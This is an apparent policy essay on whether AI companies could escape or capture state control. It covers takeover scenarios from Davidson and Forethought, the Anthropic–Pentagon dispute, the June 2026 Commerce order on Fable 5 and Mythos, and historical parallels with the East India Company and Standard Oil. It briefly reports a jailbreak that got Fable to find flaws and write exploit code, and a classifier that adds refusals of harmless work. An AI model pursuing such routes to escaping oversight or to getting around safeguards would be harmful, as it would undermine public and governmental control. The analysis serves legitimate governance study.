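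Firms today are far from either stage. No company owns half of the world's AI chips, and $1 trillion would cover about 25 years of Anthropic's computing at its recent rate of spending. The argument predicts a sudden change, though, and these figures don't rule one out.

A company has one advantage over a country in that it is usually better coordinated. It can refuse sales that would help others catch up, whereas a government has to restrain a whole economy to prevent them.

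However, the second stage would expose the company to state intervention. A company can keep a software lead unnoticed on its own computers, but it would have to build trillions of dollars' worth of factories and power plants on some state's territory, where that state could tax them, cut off their supplies or send in soldiers. Davidson expects the government to have very strong national security reasons to step in, since the company could turn that much industry into military power. The company would have to hold off intervention throughout this stage, when its ambitions would be hardest to hide.

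### Does AI already speed up its own development?

Automated AI research drives the first stage because it lets one developer pull ahead of rivals with similar chips and staff. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly research gets harder.

Suppose one round of research makes the AI 10% better at doing research. If the next round needs 5% more work, the improved AI finishes it sooner, and the loop sustains itself, with each round coming faster than the last. If the next round needs 20% more work, it takes longer, and progress slows unless the firm adds people or chips.

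AI already does much of the programming at the leading developers, but people still set the research priorities and judge the results, and AI development can't yet sustain itself without them. Measures such as the share of code that AI writes can be misleading. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast. At 95% it would go 20 times as fast. The speed of research therefore depends mostly on the last few tasks that need a person. Experiments also take up chips, and smarter AI can't always make them finish sooner.

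Developers themselves expect the loop to strengthen. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for governments and companies to slow or pause AI work, and warned that AI was approaching the point where it could make human work thousands of times more efficient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. This prediction comes from a company that sells AI. It may be sincere, and the company has better information than outsiders, but nobody can check it against a measured result.

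If one developer already had a self-sustaining loop, its lead should be growing, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed nearly level on public tests. A developer could be keeping a much better model to itself, so outsiders might be late to notice a breakaway. But both companies need revenue and investors, which gives them strong reasons to show their best models.

### The first AGI project as a government

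The economic route is slow because the factories have to be built first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a more direct route. If an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid improvement of AI by AI, is large enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. Forethought published the piece in January as unfinished work it did not intend to pursue.

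The argument assumes that developers can make AGI obey. Someone must then decide what instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would have the final say whenever those instructions were unclear or needed changing. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, the board would control a system nobody else could match. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from building a similar system. The project could also give up this power, for example by publishing the model, but only if it chose to.

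How much of this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. Forethought says that nobody yet knows any of the three, and claims only that a fast, long and concentrated intelligence explosion can't be ruled out. The third condition fits the present industry least well, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers from other companies, which could cut off their access.

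Forethought also compares AGI projects run by a private company, one government, or several governments, and considers the company the least likely to become a world government. The company's own government starts out with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take control or threaten to once the danger is clear. A government project has no such authority above it, though other countries could still threaten war or withhold the parts needed to make chips.

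This is a strong reply to the claim that a firm could escape its government's control, but it depends on several conditions. Officials have to notice in time, they have to be willing to act against a company that may be the country's greatest economic asset, and soldiers and technicians have to carry out the order. Each of these would be less likely if the company had automated its research in secret or made the government dependent on its AI. A very fast intelligence explosion would also weaken the reply, because the government's forces might become ineffective before it used them.

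The reply also does little to reassure anyone who fears concentrated power, whoever holds it. A chief executive whose AGI obeyed only him might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it, which is one reason Forethought prefers a government-led project involving several democracies. But a government that hurriedly seized AGI from a company would control the same AGI, probably without partners. Forethought expects that outcome if a private firm builds AGI first.

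### Firms that rule without outgrowing anyone

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Bremmer and Suleyman argued that technology companies could rival states without outgrowing them. They called the emerging order "technopolar" because the companies have power in their own digital domains that only states used to have. They argued that AI extends this power far beyond the internet. Outside China, a few firms decide what AI models can do, who may use them, and for what, and only those firms understand most of what they are building. The EU took a decade or more to regulate earlier digital platforms, and AI changes much faster. They therefore expected a handful of private businesses to determine the course of AI for at least the next few years, whatever officials in Brussels or Washington did.

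Events in 2026 supported this only in part. Governments did struggle to write rules as fast as the technology developed. But the Commerce Department's June order disproved the claim that companies alone decide who may use AI. Anthropic complied by shutting off the two models for everybody, the Los Angeles Times reported. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had already tested the claim that companies decide how people may use AI.

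American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. It still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought the model was too unreliable, and for mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought existing law was inadequate.

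On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

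Two courts reached different results under different laws. In the California case, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair chance to respond. She said a company could hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it in the same week. The department could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

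On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

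The judges disagreed over how much control a developer keeps after it delivers a model. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into the version of Claude that the department used, that it could not see how the department used the model, and that its two restrictions existed only in the contract. The majority in Washington worried that Anthropic could build its own limits into a model earlier, during training. Both may be right, because a government that has a finished model in its own systems has a great deal of control over that model but very little over the next one.

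The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, backed the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights, and Anthropic said publicly that it accepted this. But the same principle would let a government remove a limit on surveillance of its own citizens.

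The episode suggests that Anthropic had not grown beyond the government's reach. Within days, Anthropic had lost its largest public customer and others were frightened, and the courts intervened only later and only in part. But the threat worked because Anthropic had competitors. Hegseth told the company that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". Even so, the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while it looked for a replacement, and by August the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

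With only one supplier, the Pentagon could not have made the same threat, because blacklisting that firm would have cut off the Pentagon's own supply. It would have had to give in or compel the firm to work, as Hegseth also threatened to do. Competition between developers therefore gives a government a milder way than compulsion to discipline any one of them, and a monopoly would remove that option.

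### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as making industry self-regulation the official response to a run of AI safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat with Trump at the White House seven months after Trump had denounced the company. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and its text leaves room for later laws.

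Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the Accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its own models, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems. The companies choose their own auditors, and there is no common testing method. After a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of the year, and said they would aim to hold a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

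These measures address AI that misbehaves, so the monitoring finds nothing wrong if the AI does exactly what its owner wants. The board committee comes closest to a check on the owner, because it might object to a chief executive's plans. But the Accord was never meant to remedy monopoly, and it gives the committee only safety reports, with no power over what the company does with its AI or how large it grows.

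The Accord has no penalties and lets the companies write the standards themselves. A simpler explanation than industry capture of the White House is that the president wants the industry to move fast. The same administration had blacklisted one of the signatories and shut down its best models, which a captured government would be unlikely to do. Basu reports that the president increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, so his administration could choose to regulate the industry lightly without being pressured to.

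### Capture and merger

Capture is easier to recognise when officials want to act against a firm but find that doing so would cause too much harm. Davidson describes how a company might bring this about by warning that any disruption would wreck the economy and by making the government rely too heavily on its services. A company could do this without factories or an army. If a tax office, a health service and an air force all ran on one firm's AI, the firm could use that dependence to argue against almost any order. No government is in that position today. The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude quickly was a mild case that it could have solved with money and time.

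Merger may be the most likely of the three outcomes if AI becomes as powerful as Forethought fears, because the government's ability to seize the firm is what prevents its escape. According to Bremmer and Suleyman, the Chinese state has already integrated its technology companies into itself. In the United States, the government and technology companies remain separate enough to sue each other. A merger could happen gradually, as the British state governed India through the East India Company for decades before it took over completely.

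If a government kept tight control of its AI companies, their AI would serve that government, so people in other countries would gain little. People at home would lose a safeguard, because a company and a government that merged could no longer refuse each other. Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance, and the government could threaten to drop it as a supplier, because the two were separate.

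International rules would most help a government that was losing control of its largest firm, because other countries could withhold chips, customers and land for factories from it. A government controlled by the firm would sign whatever suited the firm, and one that had absorbed the firm would give up some of its own power by signing.

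## Who decides today which countries can use the strongest models?

As long as governments can still command their AI companies, the developers of the strongest models choose which foreign users to serve, and their home governments can overrule them. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government each made such a decision about the same family of models, less than ten weeks apart.

### How Anthropic chose its users

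On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Mythos could find software flaws, and work out how to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers got similar tools, and that it still had to develop safeguards good enough for a wider release.

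Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing with 11 American launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the first users were mainly American, though Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, could also try it.

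In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the newcomers included power, water, healthcare and telecoms organisations, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement did not name the countries, but the Financial Times, citing one unnamed person, named 14. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists them as Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All are on good terms with the United States, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

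The choice is easier to defend than it looks from the list, because countries share much of their software. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a tax office in Kenya gets the repair too. But that tax office probably also runs programs that nobody else uses, and it had no way to check them with Mythos. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need such tools, and that other developers would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run this kind of work. In the meantime, Anthropic set the conditions, and organisations it left out had nobody to appeal to.

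The European Union had to lobby for access to Mythos. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded it after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use daily, The Next Web reported. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, meanwhile, was offering the EU access to a new model of its own. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a European Commission spokesperson as saying that the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos, "if needed", once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August.

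At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in Glasswing. ENISA could not use the model yet because the EU first had to set up its own security arrangements for it. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* cites an ENISA official who confirmed in early June that the agency had no active access.

OpenAI made a similar choice in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical", the top level of cyber risk on its own scale. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. ENISA did get access to Astra, and had already received an earlier OpenAI model built for cybersecurity.

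### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went only to trusted Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, went on general sale. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off that night for all customers, including Americans. Fortune (2026) had published the news by 12:25 a.m.

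Anthropic went further than the order required because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A company that serves other businesses through shared cloud systems may not know who is using its model. Any future order based on nationality would probably have the same result unless developers started verifying it.

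Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and few could have come to depend on Fable, which had been on sale for only three days. A commentary published by the IAPP argued that the order was not a European "kill switch" because Anthropic's service as a whole kept running and the dependence was a problem for many countries outside Europe too. The same order would do much more damage if it covered a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

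Commerce relied on export law, which normally covers things that cross a border. The two models stayed on servers, and foreigners only sent them questions and received answers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that American law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Whether this covers using an AI model remains open to dispute. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that called for voluntary reviews of new models and, the Los Angeles Times noted, explicitly ruled out reading it as a mandatory licensing system.

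### Why Commerce acted

Commerce did not publish the letter, so outsiders know its scope and reasons mostly from people with a stake in the dispute. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later said the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's largest investor. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials himself.

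Anthropic repeated the test on other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order kept from them. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to get the order lifted.

The administration blamed the company's conduct as well as the model. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, and a senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company's behaviour had destroyed trust. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another explanation, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. This explanation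 rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

Hoefer sets out two theories that could justify such an order. Under the incremental theory, a government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an enemy can already do. Controls would then be rare, and Anthropic's tests, if sound, would count heavily against the June order. Under the capability theory, a dangerous ability is reason enough for control, whatever other models can do. The best argument for it is that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This theory is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some dangerous ability, so Washington could use the theory to cut off foreign users from almost any of them.

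Nationality is a crude test under either theory. As Anthropic described the order, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but not a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's safety team. The order makes more sense as a hurried attempt to keep foreign intelligence services out, but it also shut out British hospitals.

### Who got the models back

The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission also appealed to the White House because Anthropic could no longer grant access. ENISA learned in June that it would not get Mythos. An ENISA official's earlier statement suggests that the agency had been promised access but did not yet have it, although some reports describe the loss of a working service.

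Some American organisations, such as Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, still had the older Mythos Preview, which was not one of the two models that Anthropic said the order covered. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* adds that Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep it. A private company was therefore still choosing which security teams could use a model outside the order.

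On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The permission covered a list of major American companies and government agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Fable was available again to customers worldwide.

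Anthropic made concessions to get there. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to powerful new models, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government tests. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Foreign customers also had to accept the extra refusals, although nobody had consulted them about the new safeguards.

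Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. At the end of June only approved American organisations could use it, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government about the others. So even after Commerce formally lifted the controls, a European agency's access depended partly on talks between Anthropic and the government. Such informal control is harder to challenge than an order because there is no document to contest in court.

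On 10 September, more than three months after the offer, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA could use the model only for defence and did not have the newer version, Mythos 5.1. An insider quoted in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* said that Britain's AI Security Institute did not have Mythos 5.1 either. In October Anthropic opened a larger scheme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply. The scheme offers Mythos 5.1, and existing Glasswing members are included, so ENISA should in principle get the newer version.

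Anthropic publicly objected to the Commerce Department's June order and still obeyed it within hours. But a government's control over a company does not protect the company's customers abroad. Users in London and Seoul had no say in the order or in Anthropic's choice of partners in April, and could only ask for access. A rule requiring only Anthropic to serve foreigners would not have helped them either, because the refusal came from Washington.

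### What other countries did about it

Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States would never use this power. His company sells an alternative to American models, so he had a commercial reason to say so. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the EU's main developer of frontier models. The European Commission said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to run important systems without depending on foreign suppliers.

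The Commission had already proposed a law to that end, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The Act would sort cloud services into four levels of independence and require public bodies to use a higher level for more sensitive work. The table combines descriptions and estimates from Digital Magazin's *Cloud* and Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

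| Level | What the cloud service must offer | Share of public-sector use the Commission expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in the EU | 70% |
| 2 | No foreign state can switch it off remotely | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with rules on staff citizenship | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | 1% |

By the Commission's estimate, most public-sector use would need only the first level, which does not protect against a foreign shutdown. That may be reasonable for services such as parking permits. The estimate also reflects how far Europe is from supplying its own cloud services, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the EU's cloud market and European providers hold 13%.

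The Act is still some way from becoming law, and the EU aims to adopt it in late 2027. On 11 November the two members of the European Parliament in charge of it, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report with their changes. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) notes that this draft is not yet the Parliament's position. Solier and van Lanschot want one European standard in place of 27 national ones. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, they would also make private companies in critical sectors such as energy and transport assess which of their activities need the higher levels. Van Lanschot justified the Act by warning that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and that "someone else can switch it off". Parliament and the member states still have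 to negotiate.

Even then, the Act would do little about an order like the one in June. A European cloud could safely run a European or open-weight model, but it could not run Fable unless Anthropic agreed, and the US government could forbid that. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, seemed to accept this limit in September when she said that Europe needed its own computing power, above all for national security, but did not have to develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it. That plan suits factories better than cyber defence, where open models lag further behind. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, AI scanning helped to cut the average time to repair flaws by about 47% in 2025, but defenders gain only if they can count on keeping access to it.

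Washington also controls many of the chips that countries need to run their own models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. The rule also abolished a Biden-era control on exporting the trained parameters of the most advanced models, which Commerce had not been enforcing. This probably doesn't make a repeat of June less likely, since Commerce acted then through a letter to one company. Commerce has still not published a standard that foreign governments could use to judge which abilities in a model might lead to another such letter.

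## What do the East India Company and Standard Oil show?

In June 2026 the US government took only hours to stop Anthropic from serving foreigners. Governments have not always controlled their largest companies so easily. People who worry about AI firms usually cite either the East India Company, a British trading firm that came to govern most of India, or Standard Oil, which refined most of America's oil and sold lamp fuel around the world.

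Critics of the industry often compare it with the Company. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) writes of an "AI Raj" (*raj* is Hindi for rule), in which private firms take over public functions as the Company did. She accepts that Anthropic may have acted responsibly in April when it offered its strongest model to only some 50 partners, but objects that one firm made the decision with no treaty, public debate or accountability. The law professor Simon Chesterman thinks the technology giants' power rivals the Company's. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, he concedes that they may lack its economic or military weight, but considers their cultural and political influence arguably greater (Chesterman, 2026).

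People on both sides of American politics invoke Standard Oil. Harvard Kennedy School's *Robber barons are back. Here’s what we should do about it* presents today's technology leaders as successors to John D. Rockefeller, who founded Standard Oil, and the other tycoons of his time. According to Quimby's *Anthropic at $1T*, Trump's adviser David Sacks called Anthropic "just Standard Oil with better PR". He meant that its talk of safety hid an ordinary wish for monopoly.

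### How a trading company got an army

In 1600 Elizabeth I chartered the Company and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. European rivals and local rulers threatened its trading posts, so it bought land, built forts and hired guards. Later charters let it coin money, hold courts and wage war. Ministers could hardly have run any of this from London, since the voyage took about five months each way, according to ProMarket.

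The historian Philip Stern calls the East India Company a "company-state". He argues that it had been a government since the seventeenth century, when it already taxed, judged and defended the people of its settlements. In the usual story, it became one almost by accident after it won a battle in Bengal in 1757. Whites Writing Whiteness' *The company-state and sovereignty* explains that the state as we know it did not yet exist, and that the Company was one of many bodies with overlapping political powers. According to a review in the London Review of Books, the political scientists Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman also apply the term to other chartered companies, which they describe as "hybrid entities", part state and part merchant. If Stern is right, English monarchs gave the Company its powers and an Indian emperor later added more, so the Company did not take them from a government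 that was guarding them.

The Company's army grew out of Britain's wars with France, which spread to India in the 1740s. The Company enrolled a small force at Madras in 1748 and another in Bengal in 1757. Figures in *The constitution and powers of the Government of India* add up to about 54,000 men by 1772, four in five of them Indian. By the early nineteenth century the Company had 250,000 soldiers, more than many countries had, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*.

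Taxes on conquered land increasingly paid for these soldiers. In 1764, about 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 at Buxar. The next year the Mughal emperor, by then too weak to refuse, gave the Company the right to collect taxes and customs duties in Bengal, India's richest province. Net revenue from Bengal rose from £606,000 in 1764–65 to £2.55 million two years later, according to parliamentary committee figures quoted in Bowen (1987), *Lord Clive and Speculation in East India Company Stock, 1766*. The Company used taxes to hire more soldiers, who won more land to tax, in a slow version of the self-reinforcing growth that Davidson imagines for a company with AGI.

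But the Company could not control its costs. By 1770–71 the net revenue had slipped to £2 million. Military spending in Bengal had doubled to £1.1 million, and other spending there had nearly tripled to £2.1 million. The directors in London were "amazed" at the rising expenses, and they always saw the accounts late. The ship that carried news of the 1765 grant took more than six months to reach England. Robert Clive, who obtained the grant, had already written home in cipher telling his attorneys to buy Company stock, and they borrowed £54,600 to do it. So people in India could profit from news before the shareholders or the government heard it.

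### Eighty-five years of reform

Many British politicians had money in the Company. The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about it, estimates that about 40% of members of Parliament were shareholders, Common Dreams reported in 2026. In The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda writes that nearly a quarter of the House of Commons in the 1770s either held stock or drew Company pay. The Treasury had an interest too, since customs duties on the Company's imports at one time provided a tenth of its revenue. From 1767 it also took £400,000 a year directly from the Company.

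Parliament acted after the Company could not pay its debts in 1772 and asked the government for a loan. The table lists what Parliament did then and in the following decades.

| Year | Occasion | What Parliament changed | What the Company still had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The Company's request for a loan, which came to £1.4 million | A governor-general and council for Bengal, a royal court in Calcutta, and a duty on directors to show ministers their letters from India | Its trade monopoly, army, territory and taxes |
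| 1784 | War, debt and scandal in India | A government Board of Control with power over civil, military and tax affairs | Its trade, and the right to fill most posts in India |
| 1813 | Expiry of the charter | Other British merchants could trade with India | Its monopoly of the tea and China trades, and the government of India |
| 1833 | Expiry of the charter | An end to all the Company's trade | The government of India on the Crown's behalf, and a fixed dividend |
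| 1858 | The Indian rebellion of 1857 | Transfer of the territory, army and administration to the Crown | The dividend, until the Company closed in 1874 |

The Act of 1773 was a weak start. It gave the governor-general a council that could outvote him and left the directors in charge of the Company's business. Ten years later Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, proposed to replace the directors with commissioners whom Parliament would name. The Commons passed his bill, but the Company campaigned hard against it, and George III let it be known that any lord who voted for the bill would be his enemy. The Lords rejected it and the king dismissed the government. William Pitt, the next prime minister, won the 1784 election with help from Company interests and passed a milder law that let the Company keep its trade and patronage.

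The charter's end date gave Parliament an advantage it did not have to fight for. From 1793 the charter ran for 20 years at a time, so the Company had to keep asking for its privileges again. In 1813 and 1833 Parliament removed privileges simply by leaving them out of the renewal. Merchants who wanted a share of the trade knew the date years ahead and could organise for it.

How long the reform took depends on what counts as control. Parliament passed its first serious law to control the Company eight years after the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. Ministers could overrule the Company on political matters after 19 years, and the Crown took over after 93. The Company was therefore independent of its government for much less time than the full period from 1600 to 1858. From 1784 the two ruled India together, which is closer to a merger of firm and state than to a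 firm escaping state control.

That partnership did not protect Indians. Pitt's Act declared schemes of conquest in India repugnant to the wishes of the British nation, yet the largest conquests came afterwards. The Company defeated Mysore in 1799, the Marathas in 1818 and the Sikhs in 1849, and by the mid-1850s it governed two-thirds of the subcontinent. British supervision made the Company more honest and better run, which also made it more effective at conquest.

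### Who paid for the delay

The people of Bengal were the first to suffer from the Company's power. A drought in 1769 led to a famine that killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as ten million, and Mukunda notes that the Company raised taxes while it lasted. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported to the directors that a third of the inhabitants had died, yet the Company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768. The Company's debts prompted Parliament's first serious reform, three years after the famine.

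Indian taxpayers also bought the Company out. The 1833 Act promised shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year, about £630,000, charged to Indian revenues. This came to about £25 million over the 40 years to 1874. When the Crown took over in 1858, it left India to pay the dividend and the Company's debts. Indians therefore compensated the owners of a monopoly that had harmed them, because only the owners had votes in Parliament.

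Indian states tried to stop the Company from outside. In 1780 the Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad were all aligned against it, and together they might have driven it out of much of the country. The Company made a separate peace with the Marathas and won Hyderabad over, and ten years later both joined it in a war against Mysore. Weaker rulers accepted the Company's protection and paid for the troops it stationed on their territory, which helped maintain the army that kept them dependent. Governments that bargain one by one with an AI supplier could become dependent in the same way, because each gains from a favorable separate deal even if all of them would gain more by holding out together.

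France was the only European power that came close to checking the Company, and it used warships and alliances with Indian rulers. Treaties between European states mostly helped the Company. In 1731, under pressure from Britain and the Dutch, the Austrian emperor agreed to abolish the Ostend Company, a new rival that traded from what is now Belgium, in exchange for British support over his daughter's inheritance. Under the peace of 1763, France promised to keep no troops or fortifications in Bengal. Both treaties were binding international rules that protected a monopolist from competition, and no Indian government was a party to either.

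An outside power could therefore have fought the Company, but it had no forum where it could ask for limits on the Company. Countries today have such forums, which is an improvement. They would still need the agreement of the firm's home state, just as an outside power would have needed Britain's, and Britain was making money from India for most of this period.

### Standard Oil at home

Standard Oil, which Rockefeller founded in Ohio in 1870, controlled some 90% of American oil refining within about ten years, without a royal charter. How it did so is still disputed. Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* (2026) credits secret railway rebates, predatory prices (selling at a loss to ruin rivals) and acquisitions, and argues that efficiency had little to do with it. That account is too simple, because lamp oil fell from about 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 8 cents in the mid-1880s,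 partly because crude oil became cheap and partly because large refineries were cheaper to run. In 1958 the economist John McGee found little evidence of predatory pricing in the trial record. Standard had usually bought its rivals out, often on good terms.

Standard Oil's market share was already falling before the courts broke it up. After 1901, new fields in Texas supported new companies such as Gulf and Texaco, and by 1911 Standard refined only about two-thirds of American oil. The federal government had sued in 1906 under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the order to break up the company, which was split into 34 companies by the usual count.

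The Court changed who managed the oil business but not who owned it. Each shareholder received a proportional stake in every new company, so Rockefeller, who had held about a quarter of the old firm, now held about a quarter of each. Share prices rose sharply, making him much richer. The Federal Trade Commission later found that the companies mostly kept to their old sales territories and did not compete, partly because they had the same owners. Motorists saw no early benefit. Gasoline rose from about 9.5 cents a gallon in late 1911 to 17 cents in early 1913, mainly because Americans were buying cars faster than refiners could supply fuel.

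Still, the break-up did some good. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana branch, had found a way to get about twice as much gasoline from a barrel of crude by heating the heavier oil under pressure. Standard's head office in New York had refused to fund a plant. Once the Indiana company was independent, its own directors approved the spending, and from 1914 it licensed the process to other refiners. One board's mistake had held back the whole industry, and a monopoly of AI research would carry the same risk.

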